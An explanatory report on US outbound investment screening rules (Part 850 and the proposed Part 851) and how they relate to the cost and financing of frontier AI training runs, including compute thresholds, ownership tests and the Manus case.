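# Outbound investment screening and the financing of frontier AI training compute

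## How outbound screening works and how large training runs are paid for

Outbound investment screening lets a state review or ban its own investors' deals abroad, or require investors to report them. The US Department of the Treasury has run such a programme since January 2025. It covers American investment in companies tied to China that work on semiconductors, quantum information technology or artificial intelligence (AI). For AI, an investor's duties depend partly on how much computing work, or "compute", the foreign company used to train its models. Because such rules connect money to compute, a government might also be able to use them to find out whose money paid for a very large training run.

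The US rules bind US persons, meaning citizens, permanent residents, entities organised under US law, and anyone in the United States. They cover deals with companies tied to a "country of concern", currently only China, including Hong Kong and Macau. Because xAI is an American company, American money behind its training of Grok 4 in Memphis fell outside the programme, regardless of the size of the run. Different laws cover foreign investment in American developers. At best, the outbound rules could therefore show the American share of the money behind a Chinese company's training run.

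### Outbound and inbound screening

Inbound screening is older than outbound screening. The interagency Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investment coming into the country. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026), it reviews a small subset of deals, mainly mergers and acquisitions that could give a foreign buyer control of a US business. CFIUS examines those deals one at a time and can restrict them or attach conditions.

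Some members of Congress wanted a "reverse CFIUS", which would apply the same procedure to money going out. The programme that exists has no case-by-case review. Before investing, investors must determine for themselves whether a transaction is prohibited, notifiable, excepted or outside the rules altogether, according to the law firm Dechert's *The Outbound Investment Net Widens* (2026). They may go ahead with a notifiable transaction but must report it to the Treasury after closing. Prohibited transactions may not go ahead, and the Treasury can order anyone who makes one to sell the stake.

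The Treasury gets its routine information about investments almost entirely from the notifiable tier. An investor who obeys a prohibition makes no deal and so files no report, and an investor who relies on an exception usually doesn't file one either. The rules that the Treasury proposed in October 2026 would abolish the notifiable tier for AI. Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) explains that they would prohibit every covered investment in a company developing an AI system. This may well keep more American money out of Chinese AI, but it would also end the routine reports of AI deals that the Treasury now receives.

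The programme's purpose explains some of its gaps. According to the preamble to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), which contains the current rules, "U.S. investments are often more valuable than their capital alone." An American backer may also bring managerial help, prestige, introductions to talent and easier access to further financing. The Treasury targeted deals likely to convey both capital and these intangible benefits, and it excepted many passive investments that convey mostly capital. This choice is defensible given the programme's purpose but awkward for tracing who pays for training, because a dollar rents the same amount of chip time with or without advice.

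### The US rules from 2023 to 2026

Congress considered regulating some outbound investment in 2018, while writing the law that strengthened CFIUS. Business pressure, among other considerations, led lawmakers to dilute or drop those provisions, and they reformed export controls instead. The executive branch acted before Congress did, on 9 August 2023, when President Biden issued Executive Order 14105. The order declared a national emergency over the threat from countries of concern that develop sensitive technologies. It named China as the only country of concern and required the Treasury to write rules for three sectors: semiconductors and microelectronics, quantum information technologies, and AI.

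The Treasury published its final rules on 15 November 2024, as Part 850 of title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and they came into force on 2 January 2025. They rested on the president's emergency powers. On 18 December 2025, President Trump signed the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (the COINS Act) as part of the annual defence bill. According to the law firm Steptoe, the act is meant to give the programme its own legal basis, so that it no longer depends entirely on an executive order. The act's provisions run for seven years. They add Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela to the list of countries, though White & Case's *NDAA for FY 2026 and the impending changes to the US Outbound* predicts little practical effect from this, given existing US sanctions on those countries.

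The act did not change investors' duties on the day it was signed. It gave the Treasury 450 days to issue new regulations, a period that ends on 13 March 2027 by Steptoe's calculation. Under the statutory text quoted by Covington (2025), the new regulations shall "amend, terminate, supersede, revoke, or streamline" the existing requirements in Part 850 as necessary.

The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), proposed on 22 October 2026 and published in the Federal Register four days later, would create a new Part 851. The proposal calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, because an executive order of September 2026 requires agencies to use that term in certain documents. The new term does not limit the proposal to unusually powerful systems. The public may comment until 7 December 2026, and Part 851 would not bind anyone until a final rule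 takes effect.

Part 851 would govern transactions made after its effective date, and Part 850 would still govern those made between 2 January 2025 and that date. Dechert describes the new part as replacing the old one, while the National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes Expansion of the Outbound Investment Program* (2026) describes the two as coexisting, and each description is right for some deals. An investor who bought shares in a Chinese AI company in mid-2026 will still be subject to Part 850 if the Treasury asks about the purchase in 2028.

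The statutory deadline falls 96 days after the comment period ends. In 2024 the Treasury took 103 days after comments closed to publish the final Part 850, and the rules took effect 48 days later. If the Treasury takes as long this time, Part 850 could still apply to new deals in the spring of 2027.

### What a training run costs

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which Our World in Data describes as a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Chip speed, by contrast, is measured in operations per second.

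Part 850 attaches duties to AI work partly by this count, with general compute thresholds at 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP. Investors deal in dollars, so a conversion is useful. Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks the resources going into AI, and in its newsletter Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a formula that amounts to this:

cost = training compute ÷ (useful operations per second × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

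Denain and Wu put the peak speed of Nvidia's H800, a chip that Chinese developers use, at 9.89×10¹⁴ operations a second, and the H100 has the same peak. In practice a chip does less useful work than this because it spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. This estimate assumes that the chip delivers 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of the peak, and rents for $2 an hour. Over 3,600 seconds it performs 1.44×10¹⁸ useful operations, so each dollar buys 7.2×10¹⁷ FLOP. Dividing a training run's compute by this number gives its cost in dollars.

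The $2 price was well supported when Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's compute spending for 2024. Epoch called $2 per H100-hour the general industry trend and used a range of $1.50 to $3. Prices have since risen. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows typical H100 contracts rising from $1.45–1.95 an hour in October 2025 to $2.10–2.70 in April 2026. The firm's newsletter, *The Great GPU Shortage*, attributes the rise to a surge in demand for Anthropic's models and for open ones, and to buyers with newly raised capital looking for chips. In mid-October 2026, an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 and the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The table applies all three prices at the same chip speed.

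| Training compute | At $2.00 an hour | At $2.74 an hour | At $3.53 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | $140,000 | $190,000 | $245,000 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | $14 million | $19 million | $25 million |
| 5×10²⁶ FLOP | $700 million | $950 million | $1.2 billion |

The last row corresponds to Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known training run. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a newer flagship model may well have used more, but its developer hasn't published a figure.

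The table puts the cost of training Grok 4 at $700 million, but Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours at a cost of $490 million. The hourly price is almost the same, so the difference comes from chip speed. Epoch AI's numbers imply about 5.6×10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, while the table assumes 4×10¹⁴. Epoch AI warns that its numbers rest on vague public statements by xAI, so they are weak evidence against the table's assumption. For Chinese developers, the table probably understates the cost. Denain and Wu assume that the chips in their sample reach only 15% to 35% of peak speed in the main phase of training. With their ranges for speed and price, 10²⁵ FLOP costs between $12 million and $56 million.

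Claude 3.7 Sonnet provides only a weak check on the $2 conversion. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic trained the model with 3.4×10²⁵ FLOP, which converts to $47 million, and comments from Anthropic suggest a cost of "a few tens of millions of dollars". But Epoch AI derived its compute estimate from those comments, so the agreement shows only that its conversion resembles this one.

The formula covers only the cost of one successful run. It omits failed runs, earlier experiments, the generation of training data and staff salaries. The largest omitted cost is experiments and other research computing. Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of total spending on research and development compute at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. The error bars are wide and the sample is only three companies, but the result suggests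 that a developer spends roughly four to ten times as much on research and development compute as its finished models cost to train. An investor who wanted to fund a model listed in the table at $14 million might therefore have to fund a company that spends $60 million to $140 million on compute.

Epoch AI also estimated the cost of training Grok 4 on owned hardware, by adding the depreciation of purchased chips to the cost of electricity, and again arrived at $490 million. So owning costs about as much as renting, averaged over the life of the chips. But an owner has to raise the money for the whole cluster before the first run starts, instead of paying only for the hours it uses. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion. Whoever financed the building and the chips may have made the run possible years before anyone decided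 to train that model.

### Where the money comes from

AI companies finance frontier compute mainly with cash from their existing businesses, share sales, borrowing, leases, and computing supplied by cloud or chip companies. The evidence is best for large American companies, because they file accounts with the securities regulator.

The largest cloud and data-centre builders long paid for AI infrastructure out of operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests. Fortune (2025) reported a Bank of America analysis that put the five largest (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, often called hyperscalers) on course for $577 billion in operating cash flow in 2025. The bank expected capital spending to reach only $632 billion by 2029. But by July 2026, Wall Street's consensus forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 alone was about $730 billion, according to Reuters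 figures cited in The Next Web's *Big Tech's AI spending is catching up with its cash flow*. The Decoder reports that Epoch AI analysed the companies' accounts and found infrastructure spending growing at about 70% a year and operating cash flow at 23%, trends that would bring spending above cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

Companies cover the shortfall with outside money. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling equity in 2026. Younger developers have no established business, such as a search engine or an online shop, to fund them, so they have depended on investors from the start. MiniMax and Z.ai sold shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and outsiders know what the two companies spend on research compute only because of their listing documents. That disclosure resulted from securities law, not investment screening.

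Borrowing has grown just as abruptly. The hyperscalers issued about $20 billion of bonds a year from 2020 to 2024 and $96 billion in 2025. The venture investor Tunguz (2026) expects $159 billion for 2026. Elon Musk said in October 2026 that SpaceX had secured $40 billion in debt to buy AI chips and expand its data centres, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

FactSet (2026) lists large leasing arrangements alongside debt and equity as a source of funds for the hyperscalers. Leases are harder to size because the usual measure of spending leaves them out. Epoch AI counts cash capital expenditure as purchases of property and equipment, but a company that leases a data centre gets the use of it without buying it. Totals on that basis understate how much capacity the companies have committed to pay for.

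The fifth channel connects the developers to all the parties described above. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) points out that the biggest developers are planning infrastructure that costs far more than their current profits, and perhaps more than they could raise themselves. Other companies fund the difference from their own balance sheets. A cloud provider buys the chips and rents them out, or gives the developer cloud credits (a right to use its computers up to a stated value) instead of cash. MiniMax uses only cloud services for its research compute, and Z.ai relies mainly on outside providers.

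The hyperscalers' totals indicate where capital for computing comes from, but they do not measure spending on frontier training. Most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers, as Epoch AI argues, and those developers also use their share to serve customers and run experiments. A single training run accounts for a small part of the capital.

### A deal and a pool

Outbound rules apply to individual deals, in which an identifiable investor buys shares in an identifiable company, makes it a certain kind of loan, or takes a stake in a fund that will invest in it. Whether the rules cover a deal is settled on its closing date. A training run has no such date and usually no investor of its own. The company pays for it from an account that pools all its money.

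Suppose a Chinese developer has $400 million to spend: $40 million from an American venture fund that bought shares, $200 million from other shareholders, $100 million from customers and $60 million from a bank. It then trains a model for $14 million. If every source contributes in proportion, the American fund paid $1.4 million. If the company covers its computing costs out of revenue, the fund paid nothing. If the other $360 million was already committed to salaries and old debts, the run could not have happened without the fund, which on that reasoning paid for all of it. The same bank statements are consistent with all three answers, and a notification to the Treasury would record the $40 million purchase but would not show which answer is correct.

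When a developer rents chips, the cloud provider's funding also helps make the training run possible. The $14 million goes to the provider, which bought the chips earlier with money from revenue, bonds and share sales, and whose investors may never have heard of the developer. An American who bought the provider's bonds helped pay for the chips used to train the model, but has no deal with the developer.

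## Which investors and which companies the US rules reach

Part 850 applies to a deal only if the investor is a US person or has a specified connection to one, and the company receiving the money is a "covered foreign person". Investors check both conditions themselves before closing, so which deals the Treasury learns about depends largely on these definitions.

### The investor

The definition of a US person includes an American citizen managing money in Singapore, the London branch of a New York bank and a French citizen working in California. It also includes a Japanese group's subsidiary in Delaware, but a foreign company does not become a US person by owning an American one, as Mondaq's *Treasury Releases Text Of Proposed Rule* (2024) explains.

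An American firm's foreign subsidiary is not a US person, so without a further rule the firm could buy shares in a Chinese developer through a Cayman company. Part 850 addresses this with the "controlled foreign entity", a non-US entity whose parent is a US person. "Parent" has an unusually broad meaning. In the 2024 proposal that led to Part 850, it covered anyone with more than 50% of an entity's votes or of the voting power of its board, as well as a fund's general partner (its manager) or investment adviser, according to Mondaq's *Treasury Publishes Proposed Rule To Implement Outbound Investment Program*. A California firm that manages a Cayman fund can therefore be the fund's parent even if it supplied only 1% of the money and foreign investors supplied the rest. If that fund bought $20 million of shares in a Chinese developer, a notification could record the full $20 million even though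 almost all of the money was foreign.

The duties fall on the US parent, not on the foreign entity. The parent must notify the Treasury when the entity makes a notifiable deal and take "all reasonable steps" to prevent prohibited ones. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the Treasury judges those steps by considering agreements between parent and entity, the parent's use of its shareholder rights, regular training and internal reporting, and tested internal controls. A parent with good controls may therefore have complied even if a subsidiary defies them. Dechert warns managers to monitor even small investments by these entities, citing the Treasury's first penalty, which was $200,000 for failing to report a fund-level AI investment of roughly $92,000.

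Part 850 can apply to Americans in senior positions at foreign investors with no US parent. It bars a US person from "knowingly directing" a foreign entity's deal if the deal would be prohibited for a US person. The ban covers a US person who has authority to make or substantially participate in the entity's decisions and uses it to direct or approve the deal. Officers and directors have this authority by definition. Suppose an American sits on the investment committee of a Paris fund that no US person controls. If the American votes for a prohibited investment in a Chinese developer, only the American breaks the rule, not the fund. If the American stays out of the decision, the fund may invest and nobody has to notify the Treasury.

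Part 851 would extend the rule to notifiable deals. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) says US executives at foreign companies would have to report such deals personally, and expects this to complicate recusal. But the extension would produce no new reports about AI developers, because the proposal has no notifiable tier for AI. An American on the Paris committee might have to report a deal with a maker of ordinary chips, but would have to stay out of any covered deal with a Chinese AI developer.

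### The company

A covered foreign person is, in the simplest case, a "person of a country of concern" that does one of the listed kinds of technology work. With China as the only country of concern, Part 850 follows the 2024 proposal in counting four groups:

- citizens and permanent residents of China who are not also US citizens or permanent residents;
- entities that are incorporated, organised or headquartered in China, or have their principal place of business there;
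- the Chinese government, including its agencies and those acting for it;
- entities in which members of these groups hold at least 50% of the votes, of the voting power of the board, or of the equity.

Holdings are added together for the 50% test, so three unrelated Chinese investors with 17% each make a Singapore company a person of a country of concern, even if an American runs it. The threshold differs slightly from the one for controlled foreign entities. If an American and a Chinese company each own exactly half of a joint venture abroad, the venture is a person of a country of concern, but owning half does not by itself make the American company its parent.

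Under another test, for holding companies, a company outside China can be a covered foreign person if it has a board seat, a voting or equity interest, or a contractual power over management in a Chinese company doing the listed work. More than half of at least one of its revenue, net income, capital spending or operating expenses must also be attributable to such companies. The operating expenses measure matters for AI because a young developer may have little revenue but large computing and staff costs.

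The COINS Act's definition omits this financial test and relies on 50% ownership, direct or indirect, as Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) pointed out in January. Skadden was unsure whether the change would have a material effect, but the Treasury has since included a financial test in its proposal, with a floor of $50,000.

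Investors have to apply these rules to companies whose accounts they may never have seen. Part 850 calls for a "reasonable and diligent inquiry", and it treats an investor as knowing a fact if the investor was aware of a high probability of it or had reason to know it, so asking no questions gives little legal protection. One way to show diligence is to obtain contractual assurances from the company, and a refusal to give them is a warning sign.

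### A worked ownership chain

Suppose two Chinese citizens own 60% of a British Virgin Islands company, which owns 54% of a Cayman parent. The parent wholly owns a Beijing company that trains AI models and a Singapore company that sells access to them. A Cayman fund managed by a California firm plans to buy shares in the parent. Suppose also that Part 850 covers this kind of AI work.

The fund is a controlled foreign entity because its manager is a US person. The British Virgin Islands company is a person of a country of concern because Chinese citizens own at least half of it. It owns more than half of the Cayman parent, so the Cayman parent is one too. The test applies to each link separately, so the parent is covered even though multiplying the percentages gives the founders an economic interest of only 32.4% in it.

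The Cayman parent does not train models itself, though, so whether it is a covered foreign person depends on the holding-company test, not just on its being a person of a country of concern. Suppose the whole group has operating expenses of $50 million a year, of which the Beijing company accounts for $30 million, or 60%. The Cayman parent is then a covered foreign person, even if it earns all its revenue through Singapore.

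Suppose other investors buy new shares and reduce the British Virgin Islands company's stake to 45%. The Cayman parent is no longer a person of a country of concern through ownership, but it remains a covered foreign person because the holding-company test depends on its finances, not its ownership. Finally, suppose the group moves its management and most of its engineers to Singapore and trains its models there. Beijing's share of operating expenses falls to 30%, and its share of the other three measures is also below half.

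| Stage | Chinese-held stake in the Cayman parent | Beijing's share of operating expenses | Part 850 | Part 851 as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 54% | 60% | Covered | Covered |
| After the share sale | 45% | 60% | Covered | Covered |
| After the move | 45% | 30% | Probably not covered | Covered if the founders can still direct management |

Under Part 850, the move could put new investments in the parent outside the programme, even if the same founders are still running the same business.

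### What the proposal would add

Part 851 would make this kind of restructuring less useful by adding a test for any entity "directly or indirectly subject to the direction or control" of a person of a country of concern. Holland & Knight explains that control here means the power to direct management or policies through voting shares, a contract or otherwise. A 45% holder may well have that power if many small shareholders own the rest. A founder with 10% of the shares may also have it if a contract gives them the right to appoint the chief executive.

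The proposal would also widen "principal place of business" to include the place where an entity conducts its main business activities. A company registered in the Cayman Islands and headquartered in Singapore could qualify as Chinese if it did most of its work in Shenzhen. Rhodium Group expects the wider definitions to cover many Chinese biotechnology firms registered in the Cayman Islands.

These tests are harder to evade than a percentage threshold but also harder to apply. An investor can find a 45% stake in a share register, but judging who directs a company may require its shareholder agreements and some knowledge of how its managers work. The Treasury proposes to help by giving non-binding feedback on some prospective deals, and the public could submit confidential evidence about particular companies. The Treasury could also choose to publish a database of covered foreign persons,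 according to the National Law Review (2026). The database could help anyone studying the ownership of Chinese AI companies.

Part 851 would also carry out the COINS Act's addition of five countries already under US sanctions. Its entry for Venezuela refers to the Maduro regime, which no longer exists according to the proposal, and leaves out the government of Delcy Rodríguez, whom the United States recognised as head of state in March 2026.

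### The Manus case

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for a user, such as browsing the internet and writing reports. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). The company launched Manus in March 2025. The Silicon Valley venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round that spring, after the Chinese internet company Tencent and the investment firm HSG had already invested, Foreign Investment Watch (2025) reported.

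In May 2025, the Treasury was reviewing Benchmark's investment in Manus and had sent the firm an inquiry, according to Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital’s ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025). Benchmark had reportedly not notified the Treasury, on the grounds that Manus did not develop its own AI models and that its parent was a Cayman company. A legal commentary on Mondaq noted that the company had staff in the United States, Singapore, Japan and China, and that Benchmark would probably argue that it had relied on legal advice.

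The Cayman argument looks weak on its own. Under Part 850, a company's status also depends on its principal place of business, who owns it, and, for a holding company, where it earns and spends its money. Clyde & Co's *U.S. Issues Final Rules Regulating U.S. Outbound Investments* (2024) says the rules clearly include the Chinese subsidiaries of offshore holding companies. But that does not prove that Benchmark had to notify. Outsiders would need the parent's share register and accounts to apply the ownership and financial tests, and even a plainly Chinese company is a covered foreign person only if it does the listed work.

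Republican senators nonetheless portrayed the deal as effectively helping the Chinese government, according to Bloomberg Law's *Benchmark’s Manus Deal Sparks Backlash Over Chinese AI* (2025), and some rival venture investors called it irresponsible.

In the summer of 2025, the company moved to Singapore. It laid off much of its Chinese workforce, kept its core technical staff and stopped serving customers in China, according to media reports cited in *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Rhodium Group says the Treasury struggled to justify its review after the move. But Semafor reported the inquiry before the company left, which suggests that the move explains less than Rhodium implies. Moving later would not change the status of a deal that had already closed, although it could matter for the next funding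 round. The Treasury does not appear to have announced how its inquiry ended.

Meta announced on 29 December 2025 that it was buying Manus, for about $2 billion according to Reuters. Part 850 treats an American company's purchase of a whole business more leniently, because it has an exception for buying out a company's Chinese owners. But on 27 April 2026, China's foreign investment review office prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to reverse it. By then, Benchmark and other investors had received their returns, according to The Decoder's *Meta scrambles to unwind Manus deal as Beijing's deadline looms*.

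Meta cut Manus off from its internal data systems at the beginning of June. Later that month, *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that Tencent, HSG, ZhenFund and other early investors were planning to buy Manus back for $2 billion, and that Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. In July, Tencent was in talks to become the largest shareholder, according to *Tencent in talks to become Manus’ largest shareholder* (Dina, 2026). Manus resumed independent operations on 1 September and was soon hiring a team to develop products for the Chinese market again. In October, it raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital that also included Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund, according to *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars* (Boursorama, 2026).

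Rhodium Group believes the Treasury's wider definitions are "likely meant to prevent a Manus 2.0 situation", in which a Chinese company moves abroad and the Treasury has trouble showing that the rules still cover it. Rhodium is inferring the motive, but the definitions fit the case well. Manus has its headquarters in Singapore and its founding team still leads it, so the direction-or-control test would apply if Chinese citizens on that team can direct the management. Holland & Knight reads the proposal as treating a company that builds an agent on someone else's model as an AI developer, which would also weaken the other argument attributed to Benchmark.

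The case is less encouraging for tracing. A notification from Benchmark would have recorded one $75 million round. The October 2026 round was more than six times as large, and Part 850 requires no report of it unless a US person took part in a way the rules cover. If Manus builds on other developers' models, it may have spent little of even the $75 million on training its own. Under Part 851, Benchmark would probably have had to refuse the deal, so it would not have filed a notification.

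### Money outside the programme

The programme covers American investment, and foreign investment that US persons manage or direct, in companies tied to a country of concern. It does not cover American investment in American developers, or in British or French developers without such ties. It also does not cover a Gulf sovereign fund's purchase of shares in a Chinese developer, unless a US person manages or directs the purchase. CFIUS can review foreign stakes in American developers.

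Money the US rules exclude pays for much of frontier training, including the training of Grok 4 and Anthropic's models. Even if every investor complied and the Treasury published every notification, the notifications would contain nothing about the investors in xAI or Anthropic.

A defender of the programme can fairly reply that its purpose is to deny capital and know-how to rivals, not to map AI finance. According to the Treasury's announcement of the proposal, reproduced in *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026), Congress wanted to restrict investment that benefits an adversary's military modernisation, surveillance and human rights abuses. An American pension fund's stake in an American laboratory does not obviously benefit any of these. Requiring reports of every such stake would burden many investors without keeping capital or know-how from a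 rival.

This reply justifies leaving out American laboratories, but information still matters to the programme. Notifications let the Treasury learn about a sector before deciding what to ban. Rhodium Group expected the Treasury to use them this way for biotechnology, with at most a few narrow prohibitions at first, but the Treasury proposed broad prohibitions from the outset.

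## How the rules decide that a company's AI work counts

Whether a company's AI work counts under Part 850 depends on the purpose of its AI systems and the compute used to train them. If the company is tied to China, an American investor may then have to refuse a deal, have to report it, or have no obligation. Part 851 would prohibit the deal in every case.

### The three tiers

The Part 850 column follows the U.S. Department of the Treasury's 2024 rule, and the Part 851 column follows Holland & Knight's account of the proposal. "Operations" means any arithmetic operations, including those on whole numbers.

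| The company develops an AI system that... | Part 850 | Part 851 as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| it designed exclusively for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or intends for such use | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| took more than 10²⁵ operations to train | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| took more than 10²⁴ operations to train, mainly on biological sequence data | Prohibited | Prohibited |
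| it designed partly with military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use in view | Notifiable | Prohibited |
| it intends for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or robot control | Notifiable | Prohibited |
| took more than 10²³ operations to train | Notifiable | Prohibited |
| meets none of these descriptions | Outside the programme | Prohibited |

A company's AI work counts if it matches any row of the table, and if it matches more than one, the strictest applies. A notifiable deal becomes prohibited if the company is on certain US government lists, such as the Commerce Department's Entity List. Part 850 sets no minimum share of the company's business that the work must make up. Some commenters on the draft wanted a minimum, but the Treasury refused, partly because it saw no way to confine an American investor's help to the harmless parts of a company.

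The two military rows cover similar cases. Suppose a company develops software that recognises vehicles in satellite pictures. If it sells only to insurers but chose some features with the army in mind as a possible customer, investment in it is notifiable. If it intends the army to use the software, investment is prohibited. Commenters complained that investors would struggle to tell such cases apart. The Treasury suggested looking at evidence such as the developer's funding, customers, test results and training data.

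The end-use rows have no minimum compute, so an investor may have to report a stake in a company that trains a tiny model to steer warehouse robots. A notification about an AI company doesn't imply that the company has ever paid for a large training run. Commenters asked for exceptions for medical and automotive robots, but the Treasury declined because it wanted to be notified of those deals.

### How the Treasury chose the thresholds

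In its 2024 proposal, the Treasury listed 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations as options for the notification threshold. It chose 10²³ after consulting government experts and considering how many publicly known Chinese models each figure would cover. According to the preamble to the final rule, this threshold covers the lower end of the large-scale models released by then.

The Treasury considered prohibition thresholds of 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations of training compute. Several commenters asked for 10²⁶, which would have matched President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. One pointed out that some widely available commercial models had already taken 10²⁵ operations to train. The Treasury chose 10²⁵, citing the thresholds in the executive order, the expected growth of compute, and the number and origin of existing models at each level. It chose 10²⁴ for models trained mainly on biological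 sequences. One commenter had argued that those models should only be notifiable, because the relationship between training compute and biological risk was inconclusive and reports would help the government understand them.

These are reasons for setting a threshold near the training compute of the largest Chinese models of 2024. They don't show that a model becomes dangerous at 10²⁵ operations, and the Treasury didn't claim they do. One commenter argued that compute thresholds, despite their limitations, are easier to administer than other criteria.

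A fixed threshold also becomes outdated quickly. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a fixed threshold falls 96% relative to the frontier in two years. Training Grok 4 took about 50 times as much compute as the 10²⁵ threshold. The Treasury expected this, and Part 850 requires it to reassess the thresholds periodically, but they are still at their 2024 values.

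The thresholds limit what notifications can reveal about the financing of frontier training. A frontier run is far above 10²⁵, so Americans may not make covered investments in a Chinese company that develops such a model, and those who obey the rule have nothing to report. The compute-based notifications cover the range from 10²³ to 10²⁵, so they can show American money in a company that may train a frontier model later, but not in one that is already doing so.

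### What an investor has to find out

By the time of the deal, the investor must have made a reasonable and diligent inquiry into the company's AI work as well as its ownership. To judge that inquiry, the Treasury considers the questions the investor asked, the assurances it sought, any evasive answers it received, and its efforts to find other information, including in commercial databases.

Commenters objected that only the company has much of this information, and that it may be proprietary. They added that there is a lot of public material about Chinese companies, often not in English, and that venture deals close quickly. Several asked for a safe harbour, meaning a list of steps that would protect any investor who took them. The Treasury refused but promised to consider all the circumstances, including obstacles to an investor's inquiry. It doesn't expect investors to read all the public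 material, but it does expect them to compare a company's answers with other sources.

If a company deceives an investor who made a diligent inquiry, the deal is not a covered transaction and the investor has nothing to report at closing. An investor who later discovers the truth must notify the Treasury, even if the deal would have been prohibited. The Treasury can therefore learn of some investments in companies whose models use more than 10²⁵ operations of training compute. But the duty covers only facts that existed at closing. If a company begins its first large model six months after selling the shares, and the investor had no reason to expect this, the earlier purchase stays outside the rules.

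### Estimating a target's training compute

An investor who knows the size of a language model and the amount of training data can use a common rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and word fragments it learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. For these, the formula counts only the active parameters.

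The investor can also start from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the chips achieve in practice.

Suppose an American fund wants to buy $20 million of shares in a developer in Hangzhou. The developer's main model has 80 billion active parameters and was trained on 20 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × (8×10¹⁰) × (2×10¹³) = 9.6×10²⁴ operations. This is 4% below the prohibition threshold. If nothing else about the developer triggers the prohibition, the fund may buy the shares but must report the purchase.

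The developer also says that it used 4,000 H800 chips for 80 days. At 35% utilisation, the top of the range that Denain and Wu assumed for Chinese developers, this again gives 9.6×10²⁴ operations. At 15%, the bottom of their range, it gives 4.1×10²⁴. At 40%, it gives 1.1×10²⁵, and the fund would be barred from investing. The developer probably has logs that would show which figure is right, but the fund might not get to see them.

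The hardware estimate is most useful as a check on the estimate based on the stated model. If the chips could have performed three times as many operations as that model required, the fund should ask what else they were used for.

### Later training

Developers usually train a model further after the main phase. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose the Hangzhou model generated 700 billion tokens of answers and the developer trained it once on all of them. Generating the answers took about two operations per parameter for each token, and training on them took six.

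| Included in the count | Total operations | Part 850 |
|---|---|---|
| Main phase only | 9.60×10²⁴ | Notifiable |
| Main phase and training on the answers | 9.94×10²⁴ | Notifiable |
| Main phase, training on the answers and generating them | 1.005×10²⁵ | Prohibited |

The preamble leaves some doubt about the last row. A commenter asked the Treasury to confirm that the thresholds include compute used to generate inputs for a system. The Treasury replied that the thresholds refer to the combined compute required to train the system. It gave examples of combining smaller models and transferring knowledge between models, but didn't mention generated inputs. Counting the compute used to generate them seems the more natural reading, since the developer couldn't have done this training without the answers, but an investor could argue otherwise. The same doubt applies to synthetic data, which is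 training material written by a model.

The difference in this example is half a percent, which is too small for the rule of thumb to settle reliably. A cautious fund would either not invest or insist on seeing the logs. But reinforcement learning can take far more compute than it does here, and then the interpretation could decide whether a company's work counts, even if its main training phase alone is well below the threshold.

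### Borrowed models

The combined count gives stranger results when a company builds on someone else's work. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and the Treasury counts the compute for both. Suppose a start-up distils a model with 3 billion parameters from a competitor's model, using 1 trillion tokens. Its own training takes 1.8×10²² operations, far below the notification threshold, and costs about $25,000 at $2 per chip-hour. If the competitor used 3×10²⁵ operations to train its model, the start-up's total is also about 3×10²⁵, and an American may not buy its shares.

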